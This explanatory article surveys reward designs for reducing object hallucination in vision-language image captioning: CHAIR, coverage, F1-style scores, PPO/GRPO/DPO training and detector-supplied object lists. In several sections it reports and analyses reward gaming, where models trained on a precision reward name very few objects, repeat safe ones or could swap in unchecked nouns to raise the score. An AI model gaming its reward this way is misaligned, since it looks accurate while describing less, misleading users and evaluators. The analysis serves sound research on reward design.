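# Rewards that penalise hallucinated objects in vision-language models

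## What object hallucination is and how a reward can penalise it

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and generates text. Most such models combine a vision encoder, which turns the image into a series of numerical vectors, with a large language model, which uses those vectors and the user's request to generate an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People use them to describe photographs to blind users, to read charts and screenshots, and to produce captions for training other image models. A persistent problem in all these uses is object hallucination, in which the model names an object that is not in the image.

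*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example. For a photograph of a woman on the telephone, one captioning model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph contains no bench. Another model left the bench out and made no mistake. Yet the caption with the bench scored 0.87 and the correct one 0.54 on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption's wording resembles captions that people wrote for the same image.

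The bench is a typical error because it suits the scene. Nearly all the models in that study hallucinated dining tables more often than any other object, frequently after the word "sitting", and one falsely described a man on a beach as holding a surfboard. Models with higher hallucination rates also tended to make the errors a language model would make without seeing the image, which suggests that the false words came from word patterns learned from text rather than from misreading the image.

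CIDEr's leniency mattered because researchers were already using it as a reward, the number a model is trained to raise. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models with and without reinforcement learning on CIDEr. Three of the five named absent objects more often with reinforcement learning, and in the worst case the share of captions containing an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. The natural remedy is to subtract points from the reward for absent objects, which requires a way of counting them.

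### Counting absent objects

The usual count is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from the same 2018 paper. It has two versions, and lower is better for both:

CHAIR_i = (mentioned objects that are absent from the image) / (all mentioned objects)

CHAIR_s = (captions that name at least one absent object) / (all captions)

The bench caption mentions three objects (a person, a cell phone and a bench), so its CHAIR_i is 1/3, and under CHAIR_s it counts as one bad caption however much of it is right. Precision is the same information turned round: the share of what the caption mentions that is correct, or 1 minus CHAIR_i. None of these numbers falls or rises directly when a caption leaves something out. For that one needs coverage, also called recall:

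coverage = (objects in the image that the caption mentions) / (all objects known to be in the image)

To compute CHAIR, a program matches the words in a caption to objects. Rohrbach and colleagues restricted CHAIR to the 80 object categories of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. The program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars, and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles two-word names separately so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The list of objects in the image combines the labels on the outlines with the objects named in the captions that people wrote for that image. With either source alone, the program would count some real objects as hallucinated. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables,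 and people who write captions leave out many objects that are outlined.

CHAIR ignores words outside the 80 categories, so an invented chandelier isn't penalised. The matching also makes mistakes within the categories. In *CLOSE*, which describes a method where a model checks its own objects as it writes, Wang and Lai (2026) found that the official script counts the colour orange as the fruit, "seated" as a piece of furniture, and "no dog" as a mention of a dog. The script counted 440 hallucinations in captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, but 127 of them were errors of this sort. After the method had removed most of the real hallucinations, 123 of the remaining 137 were such errors. So as a model improves, noise makes up a larger part of its CHAIR score, and a reward that relied on the same script would keep deducting points for phrases such as "orange jacket".

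CHAIR and coverage can rank captions differently. Suppose the annotations for an image list a person, a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a car. A caption naming a person, a dog, a frisbee and a cat mentions four objects, one of which is absent. Its CHAIR_i is 1/4, its precision 3/4 and its coverage 3/5. The caption "a dog" has a CHAIR_i of 0 and a coverage of 1/5. CHAIR alone favours the second caption, although someone who cannot see the picture learns very little from it. The right balance between coverage and correctness is partly a matter of taste. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people in which some preferred fuller captions and others safer ones.

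### From a score to a trained model

Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's weights would change the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. As Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, this method can't directly reduce the number of objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks, because that number does not change smoothly with the weights. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the model write captions, scoring them with a program, and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

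The model first writes several captions for the same image. These can differ because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws from those probabilities. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples eight captions per image. The program then extracts the objects from each caption, compares them with the trusted list and returns a reward, which in the simplest design is the precision.

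Next comes a comparison. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), one of the two algorithms most relevant here, judges each caption against the others for the same image. If r is a caption's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four captions of the dog-and-frisbee image might have precisions of 1, 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Because only differences within the group count, every advantage would be zero if all four captions scored 3/4, and the model would learn nothing from that image. If the caption with a precision of 1 is just "a dog", training reinforces it, because naming a single correct object is enough for maximum precision.

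The update then raises the probability of every token in a caption with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. All the tokens share the caption's advantage, the accurate ones along with the false. To keep any one batch from changing the model too much, the algorithm limits how far each token's probability can profitably move. Write u for the token's new probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. Training maximises the average over tokens of

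min( u × A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds u between the two bounds. Li and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so once a token from a good caption has become 20% likelier, pushing it further earns nothing in that round.

The clipping comes from an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward that an unfinished caption will eventually earn, and the advantage reflects how far the actual reward exceeds that prediction. This takes a lot of computation when the value network is as large as the captioning model. Nguyen and colleagues used PPO but built the captioning model, the value network and a copy of the original model on one shared set of frozen weights. They trained only small additions, equal in size to about 0.01% of those weights, and a run took about a day on eight graphics cards. GRPO needs no value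 network, but it has to sample several captions per image to compare with each other.

Most set-ups add a KL penalty, a deduction for moving away from the word probabilities of the original model:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × KL(current model ‖ original model)

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities to the next token and grows as their probabilities diverge, while λ sets how heavily the difference is penalised. Nguyen and colleagues apply the penalty at every token because the object score arrives only at the end of a caption, which may run to hundreds of tokens, and the penalty gives the model some guidance before then. It also discourages the model from writing bare lists of objects, which can score as well as proper descriptions. They adjust λ during training to hold the divergence near a target of 0.05. The penalty does not measure whether a caption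 is accurate. It pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, including its hallucinations, so too high a λ would defeat the purpose of the training. Li and colleagues leave the KL term out of their objective and use the reward itself to discourage stunted or repetitive captions.

Preference tuning, most often direct preference optimisation (DPO), does not use the scoring loop. It trains the model on pairs of captions for the same image to widen the gap in probability between the better and the worse caption, relative to the gap in the original model.

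### Where the trusted list comes from

The reward is only as good as its information about the image, whichever algorithm is used. Human annotations are the most reliable source of that information, but also the most limited. COCO's annotations are free, and Nguyen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both trained on COCO images, with Li and colleagues using 10,000. However, annotations exist only for images that people have already labelled, and CHAIR's cover only 80 object categories. Adding new images or kinds of object means paying people to label them.

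An object detector, a model that finds and labels objects, needs very little compute per image and works on unannotated images. But if the detector misses a bench, a caption that correctly mentions the bench loses points. The detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried, from the YOLO family, also recognise only the 80 COCO categories, so they miss hallucinated objects outside that list, as does CHAIR.

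Reference captions, which are trusted descriptions by a person or a stronger model, can be used to check colours, numbers and positions as well as objects. Good ones are expensive to obtain. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid an annotation company to check long captions, at 12 yuan for each accurate caption and 17 yuan for each one with errors. At those prices, checked references for 10,000 training images would cost between 120,000 and 170,000 yuan. A model can write captions for far less, but it makes mistakes. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the captions that the company checked, and 26% of those for natural scenes and 90% of those for film posters contained at least one mistake of some kind. Human references can also mislead, because people leave out much of what they see, and an object missing from the reference may still be in the picture.

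### Caption length and coverage

A model's measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on how much it writes. When Nguyen and colleagues tested InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from 2023, on COCO images, its CHAIR_s was 3.13% when they asked for a short caption and 60.91% when they asked for a detailed description. This is partly because a caption with more objects has more chances to include a false one. But the rate per object also rose, from 2.43% to 27.01%. Had it stayed at 2.43%, a caption with ten objects would have had only about a 22% chance of including a false one, assuming independent errors. Asking for a short caption does not reliably prevent hallucination. mPLUG-Owl, another model of the period, had a CHAIR_s of 60.55% with the short prompt and 71.39% with the detailed one.

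In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate, but the captions averaged only about nine words. Even in captions this short, the hallucinated objects tended to come late, at the sixth word on average.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest evidence that coverage and hallucination both rise as responses get longer. They cut the same responses off at different points and measured both at each length on their benchmark, *AMBER*. AMBER has 1,004 images annotated for 337 object categories, compared with COCO's 80. Several groups of annotators labelled the images and reconciled their lists, and the team discarded images that were too hard to label fully. The model receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program then extracts the nouns, drops any that are not in AMBER's vocabulary, and computes CHAIR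 (the equivalent of CHAIR_i, averaged over responses), Cover (coverage) and Hal (the share of responses with at least one absent object, in effect CHAIR_s). A fourth score, Cog, measures how often the model names objects that annotators listed in advance as likely hallucinations for that image.

The 2023 results are outdated as a ranking, but they show how a single metric can mislead. GPT-4V hallucinated objects in more of its responses than Qwen-VL did (a Hal of 30.7% against 23.6%). But it also covered more of the annotated objects (67.1% against 49.4%), and a slightly smaller share of the objects it named were false (4.6% against 5.5%).

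Newer models write at greater length, and this complicates any claim of progress. Wang and Lai measured four open models on 500 COCO images, with a ceiling of 512 tokens per caption:

| Model | CHAIR_s (%) | CHAIR_i (%) | Coverage (%) | Tokens per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 | 14.0 | 80.1 | 118 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.4 | 7.6 | 70.4 | 188 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.8 | 9.5 | 78.8 | 402 |
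| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.0 | 11.0 | 79.5 | 437 |

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and Qwen3.5 from 2026. By the script's count, more of the newer model's captions name an absent object, but without the script's miscounts, slightly fewer do (46.4% against 49.4%). Per object, the newer model seems clearly better, with CHAIR_i falling from 13.7% to 8.6% without miscounts. Much of that gain appears to come from repetition, because a long description mentions the same real person several times and each mention enlarges the denominator. If one counts each object once per image, again without miscounts, false objects make up about 26% of LLaVA's total and 22% of Qwen3.5-9B's.

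Caption length does not fully explain how often captions contain errors. In DetailVerifyBench, Wang and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro describe software screenshots and charts. The captions averaged 196 words for screenshots and 197 for charts, but 68% of the screenshot captions contained an error, compared with 41% of the chart captions.

Larger proprietary models get a smaller share of sentences wrong. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check about 104,000 sentences from a range of captioning models. The checks found errors in 6.5% of the sentences by GPT-5, since superseded, and in 26.6% of those by ShareGPT, an older captioner. These figures count every kind of error, and for many of the models the most common was a wrong attribute, such as a colour or texture, which a reward based only on objects would not penalise. Strong models' errors are also harder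 for another model to detect. When GPT-5 judged the captions, it had about an 85% chance of rating a correct sentence above an incorrect one for ShareGPT and about a 60% chance for Gemini-3-Pro, where guessing would give 50%.

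## Training on the CHAIR score, and the switch to an object F1 score

The most direct reward against hallucination is the CHAIR score, inverted so that a model gets a higher reward for mentioning fewer objects that aren't in the image. Nguyen and colleagues at KAIST trained one copy of a model with this reward and another with a reward that also counts coverage. Both reached about 93% precision, but the first mentioned only a fifth of the objects in the images, compared with 70% for the second.

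### The model and the training

Nguyen and colleagues used InstructBLIP, which is built on the language model Vicuna-7B. They froze its weights and trained only a soft prompt and a value head. A language model turns each token of an instruction into a vector, and a soft prompt is a set of extra vectors, here 20, placed in front of the instruction. Training adjusts their values directly, so they need not correspond to any words. The value head is a single layer that outputs PPO's prediction of the final reward, and it is used only during training.

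The group also tried ordinary written prompts. They wrote eleven, including "Please don't hallucinate the objects in the image", and added one at random before each request. The share of captions with an absent object fell from 59.1% to 45.1%, but coverage also fell, from 71.3% to 63.1%. The drop in coverage is unsurprising, since one of the eleven was an instruction to keep to the central objects and avoid unnecessary details.

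During reinforcement learning, the model received a COCO image with one of eight requests for a detailed description and wrote a caption of up to 150 tokens. A program then compared the objects in the caption with COCO's annotations or, in some later runs, with a list from an object detector.

### The two rewards

The first reward is 1 − CHAIR_i, which is the caption's precision. Nguyen and colleagues expected the model to exploit it by naming fewer objects, and proposed a second reward, the Object Consistency Score (OCS):

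OCS = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

This is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, and it stays low if either of them is low. If a caption names m objects, c of them correctly, and the annotations list n objects, the formula simplifies to

OCS = 2c / (m + n)

In the earlier example with five annotated objects, the caption "a dog" has perfect precision but an OCS of only 2/6, or 0.33. The caption naming a person, a dog, a frisbee and a non-existent cat gets 6/9, or 0.67, so OCS ranks the two captions in the opposite order to CHAIR.

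Both rewards depend only on which objects a caption names, so the list "person, dog, frisbee, bench, car" would get a perfect OCS. The KL penalty is meant to discourage such lists. After "The image shows a person", the original model would probably continue with a verb or a phrase such as "in a red jacket", while a model that had drifted towards lists would write a comma and another noun. Its probabilities would differ from the original's at almost every token, and each difference would add to the penalty.

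The weight of the penalty, λ, starts at 0.1 and then follows a rule from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in training language models with learned rewards. The rule calculates the percentage by which the divergence is above or below its target, caps it at 20% in either direction, and raises or lowers the weight in proportion. With the KAIST target of 0.05, a divergence of 0.055 is 10% too high, while a divergence of 0.1 is 100% too high but is treated as 20%.

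Nguyen and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so they did not test the claim that it prevents lists, though the claim is reasonable. The penalty also does little to prevent captions that leave things out. The original model might well have written "A dog is running on the grass", so the penalty for that caption is small even if the picture contains many other things.

### When naming one more object pays

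A short calculation explains why a precision reward favours sparse captions. Suppose a caption already names m objects, of which c are correct on average, and the model could add one more that is present with probability p. Adding it changes the expected precision from c/m to (c + p)/(m + 1). The new value is higher only if

p > c/m

so the extra object has to be likelier than the average of those already in the caption. If the model starts with its surest object, no later candidate can meet this condition, and each one lowers the expected reward. The best strategy is to name the surest object and stop.

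Naming no objects at all may be an even safer strategy. Precision is undefined for such a caption, because the formula divides zero by zero. If the program treats the caption as free of hallucination, the caption is certain to earn the full reward.

With F1 as the reward, the extra object changes the expected score from 2c/(m + n) to 2(c + p)/(m + n + 1). That is an improvement if

p > c/(m + n)

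and the right-hand side is half the current F1. The calculation holds the annotated count n fixed, which is a simplification, since an object that turns out to be present may also add to that count. But Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a closely related result for classifiers with accurate probabilities: the best cut-off is half the highest F1 the classifier can achieve. As F1 cannot exceed 1, that cut-off is never above 0.5.

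A third possibility is to give 1 point for each correct object and deduct L points for each absent one. The expected gain from naming an object is then p − L(1 − p), which is positive if

p > L/(1 + L)

With L = 1 the object must be more likely present than absent, and with L = 3 its probability must exceed 0.75. The same rule appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) as an instruction for exams. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only for someone more than t confident. Unlike the other two thresholds, this one doesn't depend on what else the caption contains.

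Suppose the model can name five objects, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, in an image with four annotated objects. If it names them in that order, the expected scores are:

| Objects named | Probability of the last one | Precision | F1 | Points with L = 1 | Points with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
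| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.38 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 2.58 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 2.18 | −0.64 |

The precision reward is highest with one object, and the F1 reward is highest with four. Adding the fourth object raises F1 because its probability of 0.6 is well above half the F1 score for three objects, which is 0.77. Adding the fifth lowers F1 because its probability of 0.3 is below half the score for four objects, which is 0.82.

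F1 also has a weakness. Its threshold falls when the model is doing badly, so an F1 reward allows the most guessing on the images where the model is least accurate. In a dark, cluttered image, again with four annotated objects, the model's best guesses might have probabilities of only 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2. F1 is highest, at 0.29, if the model names all four, although on average about three of them will be absent. Under the points system with L = 1, the model would score best by naming none. Lipton and colleagues prove the extreme case, in which a classifier with no information at all maximises its expected F1 by answering yes to everything.

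### What happened to precision and coverage

These are the results on COCO test images, with F1 calculated here from the average precision and coverage:

| Reward | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | F1 (%) | CHAIR_s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.9 | 71.3 | 72 | 60.9 |
| 1 − CHAIR_i | 93.7 | 20.6 | 34 | 14.4 |
| OCS | 93.2 | 70.2 | 80 | 17.8 |

Training on the CHAIR reward gave half a point more precision than training on OCS, but almost 50 points less coverage. It also gave slightly better results on both CHAIR scores, so someone who saw only those scores would have chosen the wrong model.

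Some captions from the model trained with the CHAIR reward must have named several objects, because CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s would be equal if every caption named exactly one, and they were 6.3% and 14.4%. Other captions probably named nothing on COCO's list. Figures for a different model in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, by Lee (2026), imply that a COCO image contains about 2.9 annotated categories on average. One correct object per caption would therefore give a coverage of at least a third, well above the model's 20.6%. Nguyen and colleagues' definition does not specify what reward a caption with no objects received, and they publish no captions from this model.

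In the OCS result, the trained model's precision was 23 points higher than its coverage, a larger gap than the worked example would suggest. This is despite the fact that, at an F1 of 80%, the reward favours naming any object with a probability above about 0.4. Perhaps few objects were borderline, and the model either detected an object with high confidence or missed it altogether. The training set-up also favours short captions, for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

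The reduction in hallucination of "up to 41%" reported in the abstract is a difference in percentage points. The share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, a relative reduction of 70%. The starting rate of 59.1% is slightly lower than the 60.9% in the table above. The two figures match the group's results for two wordings of the request, "Create a detailed textual summary for the image" and "Provide a detailed description of the image". The choice of wording makes little difference to the conclusion.

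The model's starting point matters more. More than a quarter of the objects InstructBLIP named were absent from the image, whereas the newer open models that Wang and Lai measured had a CHAIR_i of roughly 8% to 11% with no special training. InstructBLIP therefore had many poor guesses to drop, which raises F1 as well as precision. A stronger model would have fewer, so it probably could not gain 20 points of precision with so little loss of recall.

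Still, the improvement is notable because the group trained only a prompt of 20 vectors. The image encoder was frozen, so the prompt could not change the information it extracted from an image. The original model must already have had much of the information needed to distinguish objects in the image from plausible but absent ones, and did not use it when generating detailed descriptions.

### Training on CHAIR with preference pairs

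A second experiment with CHAIR_i as the only signal had a much smaller effect on coverage. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B write two responses to the same request and scored both against a detector's list of objects. They marked the response with the lower CHAIR_i as preferred. They discarded ties, which left about 70,000 pairs, and trained the model on these with DPO.

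On the AMBER benchmark, the share of responses that mentioned an absent object fell from 35.0% to 14.7%, and coverage fell from 51.7% to 46.6%. Those figures come from the loosest of three settings for β, which controls how closely DPO ties the model to its original behaviour. With the tightest setting, 18.4% of responses mentioned an absent object and coverage was 48.7%. Each looser setting lowered both the hallucination rate and coverage.

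Coverage fell by 5 points here and by 51 in the KAIST experiment. The models and benchmarks differ, but the training method probably explains part of the gap. Compagnoni and colleagues took both responses in every pair from the original model, so even the preferred ones were ordinary descriptions. PPO scores captions from the current model. Once that model starts to name fewer objects, its next batch contains even sparser captions, which the reward can reinforce.

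The loss of coverage was also larger than AMBER suggested. Lee tested Compagnoni and colleagues' released model on 500 COCO images and found that coverage had fallen from 80.5% to 65.1%. With each object counted once per caption, the gain in precision offset this loss, leaving F1 at 76.5%, against 76.9% for the original model, a difference well within the margin of error.

Lee then measured how much of the reduction in hallucination the original model could achieve just by ending its captions earlier. A model ends its caption when an end token becomes the most probable next token, so adding a constant to that token's score makes captions shorter. Lee raised the constant until the original model's coverage fell to the trained model's. Ending captions earlier reproduced 77% of the improvement in CHAIR_i on these images and 61% on a second set of 500.

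The reverse test was less successful. When Lee lowered the end token's score to make the trained model write more, it recovered only 9% of the lost coverage. Nearly all the extra object mentions repeated something already in the caption. Yet the original model's caption for the same image named about half the objects that the trained model missed. Training had apparently made the model avoid naming objects it could recognise.

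The repetition matters because CHAIR_i, as Compagnoni and colleagues compute it, counts every mention. A caption that mentions one real and one absent object has a precision of 1/2, but three more mentions of the real object raise this to 4/5. Repeating the object most likely to be present is therefore another way to increase a precision reward without describing more of the image. Nguyen and colleagues define their scores over sets of objects, so repeating an object should not increase them.

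Methods that don't change the model's weights show a similar pattern. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language models with six techniques that intervene while the model generates text. Lower hallucination rates often came with lower object coverage or less detailed responses.

### Whether the shorter captions lost anything

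With the OCS reward, the average caption shrank by 26%, from 110 tokens to 81. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the captions lost nothing essential and that the model mostly stopped writing redundant or invented details. Their figures support this for the 80 COCO categories, where coverage fell by only 1.1 points. Such a small drop also means that early stopping can't explain much of the gain, since it lowers hallucination by reducing coverage.

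Caption length alone would have been poor evidence for either side, because a longer caption can name fewer kinds of object. Lee also tested RLAIF-V, a model trained on feedback from other AI models. Its captions were slightly longer than those of the original LLaVA (93 words against 90) but named fewer kinds of object on average (2.2 against 3.2).

The case is weaker for anything outside those 80 categories. In one published example, the original InstructBLIP describes an alley "lined with buildings and balconies" and adds bicycles and motorcycles that aren't there. The trained model's caption leaves out the bicycles and motorcycles, but also the balconies. COCO has no category for balconies, so if they are real, omitting them doesn't lower the reward or the coverage score. The same is true of colours, positions, actions and the words on a sign.

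Nguyen and colleagues also point to standard measures of caption quality. SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human captions, rose from 10.9% to 11.0%. BERTScore, which compares meaning, rose from 85.8% to 86.9%. But the human captions for COCO are short, and omitting a detail that none of them mentions doesn't lower a caption's SPICE score. It may even raise the score, because SPICE also takes precision into account. These measures can show that the captions stayed coherent, but they are a weak test of whether a long description is still complete.

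The same problem affects a version of the reward that adds BERTScore and METEOR, a measure of word overlap with the reference captions. BERTScore rose to 92.4% and BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, rose from 1.5% to 6.6%, while CHAIR_i barely changed (6.9%, against 6.8% with OCS alone). Some of the gain in BERTScore and BLEU may have come from captions becoming brief like the references. Nguyen and colleagues give METEOR a tenth of BERTScore's weight because it can push the model towards shorter captions. They do not report the coverage or length of this version's captions.

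Some of the remaining 81 tokens carry little information. In the published examples, the trained model's sentences often end in phrases such as "adding to the vibrant atmosphere" or "creating a formal atmosphere". These phrases name no object, so the reward cannot penalise them. There are too few examples to show how common such phrases are, or whether training made them more common.

Discounting, which has nothing to do with false details, could also explain the shorter captions. PPO in this experiment uses a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward loses 1% of its value for every token the model has to write before receiving it. Ten more tokens reduce the value of the final score by about 10%. In the worked example, the fourth object raised the expected F1 from 0.77 to 0.82, a gain of 7%. If the model needs more than six tokens to mention that object, stopping at three gives a higher discounted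 reward. Seen from the first token, the discounted reward for an 81-token caption is about a third higher than for a 110-token caption with the same F1. The KL deductions also add up over the length of a caption. A run without discounting would help to show how much of the shortening came from discounting and how much from the object score, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report one.

### Missing coverage figures and single runs

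The group repeated the training with OCS on Visual Genome, a dataset with more densely annotated images, and on LLaVA, another vision-language model. On Visual Genome, the share of captions with an absent object fell from 72.0% to 43.0%. This drop is the "29%" in the abstract, which is again in percentage points. For LLaVA on COCO, the share fell from 62.7% to 22.2%.

Both results are hard to interpret because neither comes with a coverage figure for the trained model. The CHAIR reward had also greatly reduced hallucination, and only the coverage score showed that the model had achieved this by mentioning fewer objects. The OCS reward should prevent a similar collapse in coverage, but it could still allow a moderate loss, especially on Visual Genome's crowded images, where there are more objects to leave out. Measuring coverage on Visual Genome would not have required a new method, because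 the group already used CCEval there, a version of CHAIR in which GPT-4 helps to match the objects. *HallE-Control* (2023), which introduced CCEval, defines coverage, average caption length and the average number of objects alongside the hallucination rates, so that a model cannot appear accurate by writing very little.

Comparisons with rival methods also lack coverage figures. LURE, an earlier method for reducing hallucination in InstructBLIP's captions, scored 5.1% on CHAIR_i and 21.0% on CHAIR_s, against 6.8% and 17.8% for OCS. Nguyen and colleagues took LURE's scores from an earlier publication and list no coverage for it, so it's unclear which method gives better captions.

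They also trained each model only once and picked the checkpoint that did best on validation images. Reinforcement learning can give different results when repeated with different random samples. The 50-point gap in coverage between the two rewards is too large for this variation to explain, but it could explain the 1.1-point drop from the original model to the OCS model. Another run might show no loss or a loss of several points.

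## Object detectors as the source of the object list

An object detector can supply the object list for photographs that nobody has labelled. It takes an image and outputs boxes, each with a category such as "dog" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A program discards the boxes below a chosen confidence, removes duplicates and treats the remaining categories as the objects in the image. It then matches the nouns in the caption to those categories and computes precision, coverage or F1 as before. The captioning model needs the detector only during training.

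### The YOLO runs

Nguyen and colleagues repeated their training of InstructBLIP with lists from two detectors, YOLOv8x and YOLOv11x, keeping only detections with a confidence above 0.7. The reward was again OCS, their F1 score. On COCO test images, the results were:

| Source of the object list | CHAIR_i (%) | CHAIR_s (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 59.1 |
| YOLOv8x | 7.8 | 25.5 |
| YOLOv11x | 7.8 | 22.3 |
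| COCO annotations | 6.8 | 17.8 |

With no human labels in the reward, the two runs achieved 81% and 89% of the reduction in CHAIR_s that the annotations gave.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the 3-point gap in CHAIR_s between the two detectors to detection accuracy. YOLOv11x scores 54.7 on mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, and YOLOv8x scores 53.9. The difference in accuracy is small, and the group trained each model only once, so the CHAIR_s gap could be chance. Since CHAIR_i was the same in both runs, the captions from the YOLOv11x run may have named fewer objects.

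Coverage figures would help settle this, but the group reports none for either run. An F1 reward should prevent the collapse that the CHAIR reward caused, but here it measures coverage against the detector's list, which a strict cut-off can make short.

Suppose the detector misses the bench in the image with a person, a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a car. A caption that names the person, dog, frisbee and bench has an F1 of 0.89 against the annotations but only 0.75 against the detector's list. Leaving out the bench lowers the caption's F1 against the annotations to 0.75 but raises it against the detector's list to 0.86. Training on the detector's list would therefore favour the less complete caption.

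COCO is also an easy test for these detectors. Their developers trained them on it, so they recognise exactly the 80 categories that CHAIR counts, and they had probably seen many of the training images with the correct labels. They would probably make more mistakes on photographs from other sources.

### How detector errors change what the model learns to name

Suppose an object is present with probability p. The detector finds present objects at rate r and falsely reports absent ones at rate f. If the caption mentions the object, the program credits the mention with probability

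q = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Here p × r is the chance that the object is present and the detector finds it, and (1 − p) × f is the chance that the object is absent but the detector reports it. With p = 0.8, r = 0.6 and f = 0.05, q = 0.48 + 0.01 = 0.49.

A reward that gives a point for each mentioned object on the detector's list and deducts a point for each one not on it favours mentioning an object only if the object has more than a 50% chance of being on the list. If the detector misses a type of object often enough, training on this reward would teach the model to leave out such an object even when it has an 80% chance of being in the image. More training images would not solve the problem, because the missed detections lower the average reward for naming these objects.

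If a reward requires a credit probability of at least t, the object's actual probability must satisfy

p > (t − f) / (r − f)

For t = 0.5 and the same detector, p must exceed 0.82. If the deduction is 3 points instead of 1, t is 0.75 and no object qualifies, because even an object that is certainly present earns credit only 60% of the time. The model would then score best by naming nothing, so a designer who raises the penalty to make captions more accurate could end up with empty captions.

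F1 is less affected by missed objects. Its threshold is about half the current score, so detector errors that lower the score also lower the threshold. If F1 against the detector's list is 0.6, the threshold for q is about 0.3, and an object is worth naming if the actual probability that it is present exceeds 0.45.

These error rates are plausible. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) tested OWLv2, a detector that can search for objects beyond a fixed set of categories, on COCO images. It found 56% of the objects, and 63% of its detections were correct. With r at 0.56 and f no higher than 0.05, the one-point penalty would favour mentioning an object only if the probability that it is present is about 0.9 or more. A YOLO model trained on COCO may well do better on these images.

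Lowering the confidence cut-off lets the detector find more real objects but also produces more false detections. If r rose from 0.6 to 0.75 and f from 0.05 to 0.15, the required probability for t = 0.5 would fall from 0.82 to 0.58. A lower cut-off can therefore be better for a reward, even though it makes the object list less precise. Nguyen and colleagues report results only for a cut-off of 0.7.

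A single pair of error rates also hides differences between objects. Detectors usually find large, unobstructed objects more reliably than small or partly hidden ones, so the reward would mainly discourage mentions of small or partly hidden objects. False detections matter most when the detector and the captioning model make the same mistake. If a detector reports a dining table in 60% of the rooms that have one (r = 0.6) and 40% of the rooms that don't, mentioning a table that has only a 10% chance of being there earns credit 42% of the time. That is enough to make the table worth mentioning under an F1 reward when the current score is 0.8.

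### Objects outside the vocabulary

Even a perfect detector can check only the categories it was trained to detect. The YOLO models, like COCO's annotations, cover 80 categories, and nouns outside them do not affect the reward. The program could instead count every unmatched noun as a hallucination, but it would then penalise correct mentions of objects outside those categories, such as trees.

A model could exploit this gap by replacing COCO objects that risk a penalty with non-COCO nouns, which would raise its reward and improve its CHAIR score without making it more accurate overall. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a fixed vocabulary and recommend open-vocabulary detectors for real use.

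An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and some words, and looks for whatever the words describe. Given "chandelier", it returns a box around a chandelier if it finds one. Some of these detectors accept ordinary sentences and pick out the phrases to search for, while others need a list of names. *ROVI* (2025), which describes a dataset for training image generators, points out that in either case someone or something still has to specify the possible objects.

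To measure precision, the program extracts the nouns from the caption and runs the detector on each one. This does not work for coverage, because the names of the omitted objects are not in the caption. A program could take candidate names from other captions of the same image, or from a long general list, but this adds work and more chances for false detections. The simplest open-vocabulary reward therefore measures only precision, which favours captions that mention few objects.

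### Rewards that check the caption's own nouns

In *ViGoR*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) built an early reward of this kind. They had LLaVA write five responses for each of 25,574 images and extracted the nouns from each response. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, then searched the image for those nouns. They gave a response a positive score for each object the detector found and a penalty for each one it did not. They kept the response with the smallest penalty, using the positive scores only to break ties. They also deleted every sentence that mentioned an object the detector had not found, and fine-tuned LLaVA on the remaining text.

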